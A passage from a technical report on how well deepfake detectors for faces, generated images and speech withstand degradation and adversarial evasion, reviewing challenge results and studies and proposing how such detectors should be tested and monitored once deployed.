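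The 15-point gain is for familiar kinds of damage, because the degraded copies came from a slightly weakened version of the photograph-enlarging recipe that also inspired the training degradations. The evidence on unfamiliar damage is thinner. LAA with the new training beat plain LAA by 6.8 points on the strongest setting of motion blur, which never appeared in training. But the training did include blur stretched in one direction at a random angle, which looks much like motion blur. When Hopf and Timofte left one degradation at a time out of training and tested on it, the detector did worse than with the full list but better than plain LAA.

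Training on degraded images barely improved detection of newer fakes. On part of DF40, a collection of more recent forgery methods, LAA's AUC rose from 0.636 to 0.644.

Hopf and Timofte argue that adversaries already exploit poor quality. Their example is a photograph from the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, altered to add smiles to the faces. The image is slightly blurry, and LAA labelled it real while their version labelled it fake. One image can't show intent, since copying and resaving a picture also blurs it. Hopf and Timofte say their training does not cover adversarial attacks.

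Two suggested ways to recover the loss on good-quality video are to use a larger network or to add a check that sends good-quality images to the original detector. The check would let whoever releases a fake choose which detector examines it by changing the image quality.

### A challenge with unknown degradations

The same two researchers then organised a public contest on the problem, described in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026). NTIRE is a yearly workshop on image restoration at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. The contest drew 337 participants and 57 submissions to the final leaderboard, and the report describes 14 of the methods.

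Entrants had to judge whether still pictures of faces were genuine or fake, and half of them were fake. Each new set kept the earlier fakes and degradations and added others.

| Set | Images | Added ways of making fakes | Added degradations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | FaceSwap | Noise, JPEG, blur, resizing, colour and contrast |
| Validation | 100 | StyleFeatureEditor | Two further types of noise |
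| Public test | 1,000 | FSGAN | Black-and-white dots, removal of colour, a faint enlarged copy laid over the picture |
| Private test | 1,000 | One, not named | Two, not named |

Teams could also train on any public data. The organisers released the public test images, without labels, 24 hours before the deadline and accepted one submission per team. They acknowledged that someone could still have labelled the images by hand, so they ran the leading teams' code themselves on the private test, which decided the top places.

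| Place | Team | Public AUC | Private AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ShallowReal | 0.922 | 0.917 |
| 2 | INTSIG | 0.890 | 0.882 |
| 3 | AntInternational | 0.923 | 0.869 |
| 4 | HCMUS-Aqua | 0.878 | 0.852 |
| 5 | acvlab | 0.846 | 0.801 |
| 6 | Reagvis Lab | 0.843 | 0.793 |
| 7 | Hit Virlab | 0.842 | 0.762 |

The organisers saw no major shifts in ranking and so no sign that teams had tuned their detectors on the test images. But every team's score fell, and AntInternational dropped from first to third. The extra fakes and degradations probably made the private test harder for everyone, but the losses range from half a point to eight points, so some detectors performed far better on unfamiliar material than others. Small gaps between scores mean little, because an AUC near 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.011 with 500 images of each kind.

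AntInternational had trained on images without colour and images with black-and-white dots, both of which the public test introduced. Reagvis Lab had built measures of the same two degradations into its detector. Both teams lost about five points when the private test introduced something else. This may be because they had prepared for particular degradations, though acvlab and Hit Virlab lost about as much or more without obviously preparing in that way.

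Even the winning detector, with an AUC of 0.917, would make enough errors to be difficult to use in practice. If its scores for genuine and fake images followed bell curves of equal width, it would miss about 38% of fakes at a threshold that flags 5% of genuine images.

#### What the leading teams built

The top three teams all started from DINOv3, an image network that Meta had trained on about 1.7 billion unlabeled pictures. ShallowReal adapted a large version of it, resizing each training image to a random resolution between 384 and 1,152 pixels a side. INTSIG averaged the scores of five models, three based on the whole picture and two based on the most suspicious small patches. AntInternational combined two models and extended the degradations of the Practical Manipulation Model, keeping random text off the faces so that it would not cover evidence of manipulation.

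The lower-ranked entries suggest that adding degradations in training can't make up for narrow training data. AI4Good trained on only the 500 genuine pictures supplied, with pseudo-fakes and the Practical Manipulation Model's degradations, and scored 0.687. Zeke submitted a public detector that other researchers had trained on DF40, did no further training, and scored 0.824. TCD Vision, which used the same kind of underlying network and a training stage with heavy degradation, scored 0.805. These teams differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but training with heavy degradation evidently doesn't guarantee a higher score.

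### How much did heavy augmentation add?

HCMUS-Aqua, in fourth place, is the team of Le-Phan and colleagues, whose paper describes the heaviest augmentation in detail. Each training image passes through up to 15 steps drawn from 18 operations in shuffled order. The operations fall into four groups:

- compression and resizing, including coarser colour
- noise, and glitches that imitate lost packets in a video stream
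- blur and lens defects, such as coloured fringes and dark corners
- colour casts, moiré, and text or patches covering part of the picture

Before this, the program may alternate JPEG compression and resizing up to five times, to imitate people sharing and re-uploading a file. If no operation repeats, 15 steps drawn from 18 operations can form about 10¹⁵ different sequences, not counting differences in strength. The network trained on roughly 320,000 images, so nearly every combination in a test is one it did not see in training. It therefore has to learn something more general than a list of combinations, though every step still comes from the same 18 operations.

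Augmentation brought a modest gain on the challenge's own images. It raised the AUC of one of the team's models from 0.847 to 0.871 on the public test. The gain looks much bigger on the 100 validation images, from 0.842 to 0.930, but with so few images an AUC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04. The paper's claim that the unaugmented model collapses refers to tests in which the team further degraded images that the organisers had already degraded.

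*LOGER* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from INTSIG, separates the effect of degradation from the effect of more varied data. One model had a validation AUC of 0.560 when trained only on the 1,000 official images. Adding 20,000 images from public collections raised this to 0.771, changing the loss function raised it to 0.788, and degrading the training images raised it to 0.846. For a second model, degradation added 2.4 points. The official images were already degraded, so the comparison does not start from a detector trained on clean media, and the same caution about 100 images applies.

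The paper also shows that a near-perfect score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. A single DINOv3 network, trained on the HydraFake collection without degradation, correctly classified 99.4% of that collection's test images, including images from sources absent from the training data. The same kind of network, trained with varied outside data, reached an AUC of 0.771 on the challenge's validation images.

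Wu and colleagues also tested several ready-made detectors on those 100 images. Reality Defender, a commercial service, had an AUC of 0.70, and three general-purpose chatbots that their makers have since replaced had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.56.

### The same question for generated images

A sister contest at the same workshop covered pictures generated from text prompts instead of altered faces. According to *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), 511 people registered and 20 teams submitted valid final solutions. The dataset has 108,750 genuine images and 185,750 generated by 42 systems. The organisers degraded half of the test images, both genuine and generated. Each received one to five random changes from a list of 36, ranging from simple blur to neural compression and attacks designed to erase watermarks. The organisers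 used their own detectors to find which changes were hardest and made the sets progressively more difficult.

They reported separate AUCs for untouched and degraded images and ranked the teams on the degraded ones. The table gives averages over two test sets.

| Place | Team | Untouched | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MICV | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| 2 | Ant International | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| 3 | TeleAI-TeleGuard | 0.979 | 0.925 |
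| 5 | vincentlc | 0.953 | 0.873 |
| 9 | Shallow Real | 0.995 | 0.834 |

Shallow Real, the winner of the face contest, came ninth here with essentially the same network. On untouched images it nearly matched the leaders, ranking about 0.5% of pairs wrongly, compared with about 0.3% for MICV. On degraded images, those shares rose to 16.6% for Shallow Real and 2.8% for MICV.

Both leaders combined several networks and trained them on several levels of damage, whereas Shallow Real used a single network and the organisers' standard augmentation. Ant International prepared four versions of about a million images, ranging from untouched to six distortions applied in a row, and used them to train two networks with seven billion parameters each. The resulting detector processes about 2.2 images a second on a powerful graphics processor, so scoring every frame of a one-minute video at 25 frames a second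 would take over 11 minutes.

Some of the robustness came from developers knowing what distortions the test was likely to contain. TeleAI-TeleGuard added three distortions to its training because they matched what it saw in the validation images. The vincentlc entry used the organisers' own distortion program in training. This is sensible in a contest, but defenders don't get samples of an adversary's distortions in advance. The high scores therefore measure how well detectors perform when their developers have a good idea of which distortions to expect. The face contest, where scores fell again on the private test, is closer to a defender's situation.

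### Speech

*Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection*, an entry to the ASVspoof 5 challenge from October 2024, applied the same idea to AASIST. The team took a random tenth of the training files, 18,235 clips, and made nine altered copies of each, which nearly doubled the training set. Five copies had different types of added noise, and the other four had simulated echo, MP3 compression, a changed sampling rate or a filter that removes high frequencies.

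The network could learn very little from some of the copies. The filter removed frequencies above 8,000 hertz, but audio sampled 16,000 times per second contains none. Half of the possible new sampling rates were higher than the original, and raising the rate removes no information.

The trained detector had an equal error rate of 25.3% on the challenge's evaluation set. The rate was 16.9% on uncompressed speech and 18.0% on MP3, which the training had included. It rose to 27.1% on EnCodec speech, which the training had not included, and to between 28.8% and 32.5% on three codecs at telephone bandwidth. The training included speech reduced to telephone bandwidth, but only in about one file in 75, which may have been too few to help.

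Deliberate attacks on detectors did more harm than any codec. The error rate on speech from one synthesis system was 14.9%. Applying an adversarial attack called Malafide to the same speech raised it to 30.2%, and adding a second attack raised it to 41.2%. The training data included random damage but no examples of either attack.

The paper was meant to test whether augmentation improves AASIST, but its results can't show this because it reports no run without augmentation. The experiments described earlier give better evidence on speech. Training with recorded room responses reduced the error on re-recorded clips, but much of it remained. Training on neural codecs helped on some collections and hurt on others. Detectors have also improved greatly on ASVspoof 5 since 2024, so the 25.3% figure is out of date.

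### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training searches for the most damaging permitted change instead of choosing damage at random, as augmentation does. It needs much more computation than augmentation because every training step includes a search.

Tau-Anchor, described earlier, shows that this can hold up against changes of a few grey levels. Its protection covers the kinds of change the search was allowed to make, so a network hardened against tiny changes in pixel values has not been trained to handle re-recording or a phone codec.

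The protection also depends on which detector the search ran against. In training, the program computes each change against the network's current state. An outside adversary computes changes against a different network, perhaps trained on different data. Those changes usually do less damage because they exploit another model's weaknesses, but the hardened network hasn't been trained on them either. A test can't show how these two effects balance if it attacks only with copies of the defended network or uses only the defender's data. The face contest entries don't provide this evidence. AI4Good called its method adversarial training, but its description mentions pseudo-fakes and random degradations and no search.

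Training on the worst group of clips takes less compute than finding the worst change to each clip. The acvlab team sorted its training images by quality and gave more weight to whichever group the detector handled worst. Suppose 80% of the images are good, with an average loss of 0.2, and the rest are split evenly between medium quality (0.4) and poor (0.9). Ordinary training minimizes the overall average of 0.29, which comes mostly from the good images, while the group method concentrates on the poor ones. The team placed fifth, but the report gives no score for the same detector without the method, so the method's contribution is unknown.

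### Cleaning the input

Instead of changing the detector, a developer can try to clean each clip before scoring it, which researchers call purification. One method adds some noise to the clip to mask the adversary's changes, then rebuilds a clean version with a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn noise into realistic sound or pictures.

A purifier has to remove the adversary's change, keep the traces of synthesis, and leave no traces of its own. These aims conflict because adding more noise removes more of the adversary's change but also hides the faint traces that distinguish a fake. The model then has to generate more of the rebuilt clip, so a genuine recording comes out partly synthetic. In the DAC codec experiment described earlier, rebuilding genuine speech at a low bitrate made it look fake to AASIST. For filmed screens, software that removed moiré usually lowered detection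 further.

Restoring a degraded picture is safer if the system uses the restored copy only to locate the face and then crops the original file, so that the detector never analyzes invented detail. A standard face finder failed on 15% of the pictures in the face contest, and Le-Phan and colleagues reduced this to 1.8% by retrying on filtered, sharpened and restored copies. One of their tools, GFPGAN, can invent detail because it redraws damaged faces with a trained generator. If every attempt to find a face fails, their system relies on its other two models, which don't need a face crop.

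### Flagging altered inputs

A system could also flag signs that someone has altered a clip to fool the detector, but ordinary handling alters clips more than a careful adversary does. Saving a photograph as a JPEG typically changes many pixel values by several grey levels, while an adversary who searches for a change that fools the detector may need to shift values by only one or two. A system tuned to flag small irregularities will therefore tend to flag ordinary JPEG re-encoding.

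Suppose a platform receives 10,000 pictures, of which 9,000 have been innocently re-encoded and 10 contain a searched change. A flagger that catches all 10 but also flags a fifth of the re-encoded pictures raises 1,810 warnings, of which about one in 180 is correct. The developer can train the flagger to ignore ordinary JPEGs, but the adversary can then save the altered picture as a JPEG. In the tests of searched changes to video described earlier, most successful evasions still worked after re-encoding at default quality.

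High accuracy in telling attacked clips from untouched ones therefore proves little. A convincing test also needs genuine and fake clips that people have compressed, resized and forwarded in the usual ways, and attacks the developer didn't use in training.

### Declining to answer

Training cannot recover evidence that degradation has destroyed, and without that evidence a detector can only guess or abstain. Among the images that Wu and colleagues' system misclassified, the missed fakes typically had heavy noise, severe blur, extreme darkness or no colour. The genuine images it flagged as fake had strong lens flare, colour noise or heavy compression. Wu and colleagues conclude that extreme degradation erases the boundary between genuine and fake, and they propose detectors that take input quality into account. A system that abstained on such images would have a lower error rate on the images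 it did classify.

The simplest rule is to abstain when the detector's score is close to the threshold. In tests by Le-Phan and colleagues, a model trained without augmentation gave one fake with heavy added noise a 0.46 probability of being fake, and another of the team's models gave it 0.50. Abstaining on scores between 0.4 and 0.6 would have prevented both misses. But a detector can also be wrong with high confidence. LAA easily recognised a picture of Donald Trump's face on Boris Johnson's head as fake, but after Hopf and Timofte added a little noise, it classified the picture as real with very high confidence, so this rule would not have caught the error.

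Another rule has the detector abstain when a clip's quality falls below a minimum. An adversary can degrade a fake until the evidence is gone, then use an enhancement tool to make it look sharp enough to pass the check. To catch this, the quality measure would have to detect missing evidence, which is harder than detecting blur.

An adversary may also want the detector to abstain. If a platform publishes clips the detector can't judge, degrading a fake until the detector abstains works as well as fooling it. If the platform blocks those clips, it shuts out people with poor connections, and someone who wants to suppress a genuine recording can circulate a degraded copy. If an abstention casts enough doubt on genuine footage, the adversary doesn't need the detector to label it fake.

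Sending these clips to human reviewers works only if there are few of them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 clips are fake and adversaries degrade every fake past the limit. If 5% of the genuine clips are also too poor to judge, reviewers receive 595 clips, of which one in six is fake. If 60% of the genuine clips are that poor, as could happen on a service used mostly over weak phone connections, reviewers receive 6,040 clips, of which one in 60 is fake. Reviewers may also do no better than the detector, since heavy compression made people less accurate too.

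Abstention is most useful when the operator can get better evidence. A bank that can't tell whether a voice is real can call the customer back on a known number, and a journalist can ask for the original file. Neither step depends on the quality of the clip the adversary sent.

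## How should detectors be tested against a chosen degradation?

A bank that screens phone calls for cloned voices needs to know how many fakes would get past its detector, at the threshold it uses, if the caller chose how to degrade the audio. Most published results don't provide this number, because researchers usually compare detectors on a shared set of clips and choose the threshold afterwards. The steps below are designed to measure it.

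### Describe the adversary

The tester first writes down what the adversary can learn about the detector, because a search for damaging degradations does far more harm when the adversary knows the detector well. Someone phoning a bank may find out only whether the call went through. Someone using a public detection website sees a score for every upload, and someone attacking an open-source detector has the whole model.

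The errors that matter in a test depend on the adversary's aim. A bank mostly fears fakes that pass as real, while a newspaper checking leaked footage also has to worry about real footage being flagged as fake. If the system can abstain, the tester should also count the clips an adversary could degrade until the system labels them "too degraded to judge".

The tester then lists the allowed degradations, the range of strengths for each and the number that may be applied in sequence. The tester also needs a rule for when a fake is too damaged to deceive anyone. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) has a workable rule for speech, which keeps an altered clip only if fewer than 15% of the words in a speech recogniser's transcript change and a speaker-comparison program still rates the voice as sufficiently similar. In one run, 72% of the candidate changes failed this check. Both measures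 come from software, so a careful tester would also have people listen to a sample.

Writing the list before running the detector stops a developer from quietly dropping the conditions that turn out badly.

### Fix the threshold

The tester sets the threshold on clean genuine recordings that appear nowhere else in the test, for instance so that the detector flags 5% of them, and then keeps it fixed. A bank using the detector will also have to keep its threshold fixed, since it can collect plenty of genuine calls but has no labelled examples of next month's attack to retune on.

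A test needs many genuine recordings to measure a detector's false-alarm rate precisely. If a detector flags 5 of 100 genuine clips, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 2% to 11%. If it flags 50 of 1,000, the interval runs from about 4% to 6.5%.

A bank whose genuine calls all arrive over phone lines could reasonably set a second threshold using ordinary phone calls and report results for both thresholds. It should not use the degraded fakes in the test to set either one.

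### Test four groups of clips

The tester needs genuine clips and fakes, each both clean and degraded. Different pairs of groups answer different questions.

| Genuine clips | Fakes | What the pair represents |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Performance with no degradation |
| Clean | Degraded | An adversary hiding a fake |
| Degraded | Clean | Framing, or honest people on bad connections |
| Degraded | Degraded | A platform or phone network that processes everything |

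A hypothetical detector shows why the four groups need separate error rates. Suppose its scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 for clean genuine clips and at 3 for clean fakes. The threshold is 1.645, which flags 5% of the clean genuine clips.

| What the degradation does to the scores | Genuine flagged | Fakes caught | EER | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 91% | 6.7% | 0.983 |
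| Lowers fakes to a mean of 1.5 | 5% | 44% | 22.7% | 0.856 |
| Raises both kinds by 1 | 26% | 99% | 6.7% | 0.983 |
| Lowers both kinds by 1 | 0.4% | 64% | 6.7% | 0.983 |

The EER and the AUC depend only on how the scores of genuine and fake clips compare with each other, so a paper that reported only these measures would show no change if every score shifted by the same amount. The errors at a fixed threshold would change. Among 100,000 clips that include 100 fakes, raising every score by 1 increases the number of false alarms from about 5,000 to about 25,900, and lowering every score by 1 lets 36 of the 100 fakes through instead of 9.

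When degradation shifts only the fakes' scores, the EER rises to 22.7%, but this understates the adversary's gain because the detector misses 56% of fakes at its existing threshold. To reach the EER, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.75 and flag about 22,600 genuine clips. Choosing that threshold would also require labelled degraded fakes.

Degradation also affects real detectors' results on genuine and fake clips differently. *DeePen* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) applied 17 ordinary changes to genuine and fake speech separately. Background music mostly made genuine speech look fake. It cut the share of one collection's genuine clips that Raw PC-DARTS, an open detector, classified correctly from 99% to 22%. Removing low frequencies or inserting silence mostly helped fakes pass. Every commercial system tested failed on at least one change. CivicBench likewise measured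 evasion and framing separately.

### Vary the strength, and keep some degradations back

Testers should try each degradation at several strengths, from barely noticeable to the point where the fake stops convincing people, because errors don't always grow steadily with strength. In the experiment on President Bongo's address and similar footage, heavy compression lowered a detector's scores at full resolution and raised them at 240p. Testers should also try some combinations of degradations. They should report results for each strength separately, because an average can hide the one setting at which most fakes pass.

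Some degradations have to stay out of the detector's training, or the test will only measure how well the developer predicted which degradations the testers would use. The NTIRE face contest did this by keeping two unnamed degradations for its private test.

Holding out whole families of similar changes from training is better than holding out single ones. In *DeePen*, Müller and colleagues retrained a detector on speech with added music, and its accuracy rose by 7.8 percentage points on speech with music and by 7.2 on speech with background noise. A detector trained on music would therefore be partly prepared for a test that held out only noise. Retraining on the changes themselves fixed only some of the failures.

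A held-out set also wears out. Once a developer has changed the detector in response to the results, the next test needs new degradations.

### Report three miss rates and the number of tries

The tester should report all three miss rates defined earlier (average, worst single degradation and worst for each clip), and the same three rates for false alarms to cover framing. If the list of degradations is short, the tester can run all of them on every clip. Twenty degradations, used singly or two in a row, make 421 versions of each clip, including the untouched original, so 1,000 fakes need 421,000 runs of the detector.

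Random changes such as noise are harder to test thoroughly because each draw is different. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* reports that it took around 10,000 noisy copies per image to get a stable estimate of how often two small image networks changed their answers.

The per-clip rate is calculated as if the adversary could try every allowed degradation, but most can't. If a fake passes under 4 of 20 allowed degradations, an adversary who picks one at random succeeds 20% of the time. With five different random tries the chance is 72%, and with all twenty it is certain. Testers should report how many tries they allowed, and preferably show how the miss rate grows with that number.

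The number of tries matters even more for searches that adjust a file step by step. In the student paper *Nearly Solved?*, Levy and Liebmann (2024) ran the same search with the same settings against two image detectors. It hid about 70% of the fakes that one detector had caught and about 30% of those the other had caught. The search was limited to 100 rounds of ten candidates, and against the weaker detector it averaged 1,010 queries per batch of images, so it seems to have reached that limit. Either figure might have been higher with more queries, so a success rate means little without the query limit.

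Adaptive searches are still not routine in speech research. *Pitch Imperfect* (2025) altered clips to fool the RawNet2 detector in an average of 22 steps under the tightest limit it tried. It argues that future competitions should include adversaries who adapt.

### Give the uncertainty

A detector that catches all of 100 fakes could still have a true miss rate of about 3%. Testing many degradations and reporting the highest measured miss rate tends to overstate the detector's weakness, because the highest measurement is usually high partly by chance. Suppose a detector's true miss rate is 20% under each of 20 degradations, and the tester tries each degradation on a different 100 fakes. Each measured rate has a standard error of four percentage points, and the highest of the twenty will typically be around 27%. The tester can avoid this bias by using half of the fakes to choose the worst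 degradation and the other half to measure its miss rate.

Detector errors also tend to be correlated among clips from the same source. Testing on a thousand fakes from four generators therefore gives little evidence about performance on a fifth, even if the usual confidence interval is narrow. Resampling whole generators and whole speakers, instead of single clips, gives a more realistic interval, though it will be crude with only four generators.

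### Tests on real incidents

Some researchers collect fakes that have already circulated instead of degrading clips themselves. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered media that people had submitted during 2024 to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service, or flagged on X. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

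Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested nine open detectors, three for each medium, and compared their AUCs with those on the test sets in the detectors' original papers. The average fall was 48% for audio and 45% for images. The paper reports 50% for video, but its figures for the three video detectors give about 41%. A detector whose AUC starts near 1 and falls by half performs about as well as chance. The best open detector had an AUC of 0.63.

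The best commercial detectors did better, with accuracies of 78% on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. These were the versions available in December 2024, so they are out of date. The audio figure is probably too high. When Chandra and colleagues could not trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake. They acknowledge that this makes the labels depend on the detectors.

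They also excluded files from a detector's score if the detector couldn't process them. That is understandable when comparing models, but in use someone has to decide what to do with such files, and an adversary could produce them on purpose. A test for an operator should count them as a separate outcome.

Retrained audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, mainly because they missed more fakes. The people who made those fakes may have added music to get past a detector or just because videos tend to have music, and collecting incidents can't settle which. The incidents show what people did in 2024, when most of them probably weren't thinking about any particular detector, not what they would do if a platform started blocking their clips.

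#### The Purdue study

*Fit for Purpose*, by a team at Purdue University, tests detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from social media. It uses the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, a public record of political fakes introduced in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024). The images and videos include misleading edits and memes as well as deepfakes, so some detectors were tested on material they were not designed for.

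About 86% of the images and 82% of the videos were fake, so a program that always answers "fake" would be about 86% accurate on images and 82% accurate on videos. Four of the nine commercial tools tested on images beat that baseline, and none of the three tested on video did. One of the fifteen academic and government detectors beat the baseline on the two sets combined.

The published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts for two commercial video detectors.

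| Video detector | Fakes missed, of 141 | Genuine flagged, of 32 | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive Moderation | 93 | 3 | 44.5% | 0.780 |
| AI or Not | 24 | 19 | 75.1% | 0.594 |
| Always "fake" | 0 | 32 | 81.5% | 0.5 |

Hive ranked the videos best but had the worst accuracy, because its threshold was far too high for this material. One sentence in the paper describes Hive as tending to flag real videos, but the counts show the reverse. AI or Not had respectable accuracy but flagged more than half of the genuine videos. Because the test included only 32 genuine videos, Hive's low false-alarm rate of 9% has an interval from about 3% to 24%.

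On images, the detector from the identity-verification company Incode had an accuracy of 91% and a miss rate of 2.6%, the lowest of any commercial tool. Incode's founder, Ricardo Amper, quotes both numbers in an article for The Hacker News, along with an accuracy of 77% and a miss rate of 10.5% on video. He leaves out the AUCs, which were 0.527 on images and 0.447 on video.

The missing figures matter because they set a minimum for the false alarm rate. Every fake that a detector catches has a higher score than every genuine clip it doesn't flag. If it catches 97.4% of fakes and leaves a share *s* of genuine clips unflagged, its AUC must be at least 0.974 × *s*. An AUC of 0.527 means that *s* is at most 54%, so Incode's detector wrongly flagged at least 46% of the genuine images it accepted. The same calculation for video gives a false alarm rate of at least 50%. This assumes that the verdicts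 and the AUC came from the same scores. Incode's tool is for identity checks and refused files without a large enough face, so its figures cover only some of the clips.

The Purdue team also degraded the clips further, including with blur, JPEG compression and rotation. For most academic and government detectors, the AUC stayed within about 10% of its previous value. The team attributes this to social media having already processed the clips, which seems right. The AUC of a detector near chance also has little room to fall. For both reasons, the result is not good evidence that the detectors resist a chosen degradation.

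### Letting a program search

*Proteus* comes closer to simulating an adversary who adapts. The program runs at Resemble AI, which sells an audio deepfake detector, and attacks that detector using only the scores it returns for submitted clips.

The program has 35 kinds of change, such as codecs, noise and echo, with about 110 settings in all. It tries every setting on a clip, keeps the ones that change the score most, extends each with every compatible setting, and repeats. Trying every three-step chain would take about 1.3 million attempts per clip. In the run Müller and colleagues report, the program generated 17,405 chains of two or three steps, of which 4,847 left the words and the voice recognisable.

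Some chains had much larger effects than their separate steps would suggest. In one, automatic volume adjustment raised a genuine clip's score by 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the MP3 compression that followed raised it by another 0.51. Testing each change separately would have missed this. The search can also miss such chains because it drops any first step that has little effect alone, so its results are a lower limit on what an adversary could do.

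The 100 chains with the largest effect all made genuine speech look fake. On the company's website, Müller and colleagues call this "the right failure mode" for a security detector and say they found no reliable way to make a fake pass as genuine.

The published evidence is too limited to support that reassurance. The run used eight recordings, four of them fake. The list of 100 also ranks chains by how far they move the score, but a fake passes as soon as its score falls below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a fake that falls from 0.95 to 0.40 passes, yet the chain that caused this shift of 0.55 would rank well below chains that move a genuine clip by 0.9. The paper reports neither the share of fakes that passed nor any error rate. Flagging real callers is also harmful, as the company concedes.

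Resemble AI retrains its detector on the chains that the search finds, then runs the search again. This is good practice, but the second search draws on the same 35 kinds of change, so it can show that a repair worked but not whether the detector handles other kinds. The company could test that by leaving a few kinds out of the retraining.

### What the biometric standard does with the worst case

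Makers of fingerprint readers and face scanners have faced a similar problem for longer. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test whether such a device detects a presentation attack, such as a rubber finger on the sensor.

In the introduction to the current edition, ISO/IEC (2023) compares two systems on ten types of attack, with 100 attempts each. The first catches every attempt of nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% of the attacks overall. The second catches 85% of every type. The first system is worse for security, because an attacker who learns about the tenth type will get through every time. It would be better only if something else kept attackers from using that type. In this report's terms, the average miss rates are 10% and 15%, and the worst-single rates are 100% and 15%.

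In the standard, the miss rate is called the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), and the false-alarm rate is called the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER). *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026), a paper on iris scanners, defines APCER separately for each type of attack. It notes that researchers still publish the average of APCER and BPCER, although the standard's 2017 edition deprecated it.

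Papers differ on how to combine the separate rates into one number. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes APCER as the maximum error over the attacks, while *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity-document fraud, defines it as the proportion of attacks that get through. In the ten-attack example, the first definition gives 100% and the second 10%, so readers have to check which one a paper uses.

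The survey also describes a common practice of reporting the false alarm rate at the threshold where the detector misses 10%, 5% or 1% of attacks. This is more useful than an EER to someone who can tolerate a certain miss rate. But if the tester finds that threshold using the test attacks, the result has the same flaw as the EER, because an operator couldn't have found the threshold beforehand.

Deepfake testers can borrow the ISO/IEC standard's approach, but they can't simply claim to follow it, because it covers only attacks at the capture device. Playing a cloned voice to a microphone could count, but uploading a degraded file does not. According to the standard, error rates for one set of attack types may not hold for another, and the number of attempts a test needs grows in proportion to the number of types. Both points apply equally to codecs.

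### Government tests in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing guidelines for forensic examiners who want to check a detector before using it on evidence. According to NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, first published in May 2026, examiners should test with "dirty" material, such as low-bitrate surveillance footage and files that social media has recompressed. They should train detectors on older fakes and test them on both older and newer ones. To measure results, the guidelines rely on the ROC curve, which plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine clips flagged at every threshold, and the area under that curve (AUC).

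The choice of measures is the weak part. NIST values them because they don't depend on a threshold, but a forensic examiner who tells a court that a recording is fake has applied a threshold. In the invented example above, the ROC curve would be identical whether the detector flagged 5% of genuine clips or 26%. Adding the error rates at a threshold fixed on clean recordings would take almost no extra work.

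A second NIST project, the *GenAI* benchmark on deepfakes, comes closer to testing deliberately chosen changes. Its organisers start from synthetic faces, alter them with adversarial attacks and keep the ones that people still find realistic. NIST's description doesn't include results or details of how much access the attackers have to the detectors.

The UK government announced a framework for evaluating detectors in early 2026, in *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*. The Home Office is working on it with several other departments and the Alan Turing Institute. A government case study lists impersonation, fraud and non-consensual sexual images as the problems to test against, and says the results are still to come. The Home Office also ran a challenge that combined benchmark tests with a live event in January 2026, according to CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection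 Challenge*. Biometric Update reports that the event lasted four days. Unlike a fixed benchmark, a live event could let participants change their fakes after seeing how a detector responds, but neither account says whether they did.

### After the detector goes into use

A test can measure how many fakes a detector misses under the listed changes, from the tested generators, within the stated number of tries. It can't show that the detector catches all other fakes, or how likely anyone is to try to evade it. Chandra and colleagues warn that collections of deepfakes can quickly become outdated. Operators therefore need to keep checking their detectors, and some of the obvious checks don't work.

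Counting the clips a detector flags will reveal some problems, but it can miss evasion. In the invented example, raising every score by 1 increases the number of flagged clips from about 5,090 to about 26,000, which is easy to notice. If adversaries instead degrade all 100 fakes, the number falls only to about 5,040. The number of false alarms alone varies by about 70 from one batch of 100,000 clips to the next, so a drop of 50 would not stand out.

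Checking a random sample of the unflagged clips doesn't help much either, because only 56 of about 95,000 are fakes, or one in 1,700. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of them would come across fewer than one fake on average, and would still have to recognise it.

The bank can instead test the detector with its own fake calls. Staff make new ones each month, degrade them in ways the developers haven't seen, and record how many the detector misses at the threshold in use. The bank learns more about its miss rate from a hundred such calls than from 100,000 ordinary ones. NIST similarly recommends repeating the tests whenever the software changes and periodically reassessing the tool against new threats.

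Confirmed frauds are also useful if the bank kept the audio exactly as it arrived, along with the detector's score and version. Investigators can then add the degradation used in the fraud to the allowed set and measure how many other fakes it would have hidden. These cases aren't a fair sample, because they include only the frauds that somebody noticed.

Repeated submissions of nearly the same clip can mean that someone is searching for a version that passes the detector. On a platform where people forward videos to each other, they can also mean that the video is popular. The signal is clearer for a bank, since few customers have an innocent reason to make the same call many times with slightly different sound.
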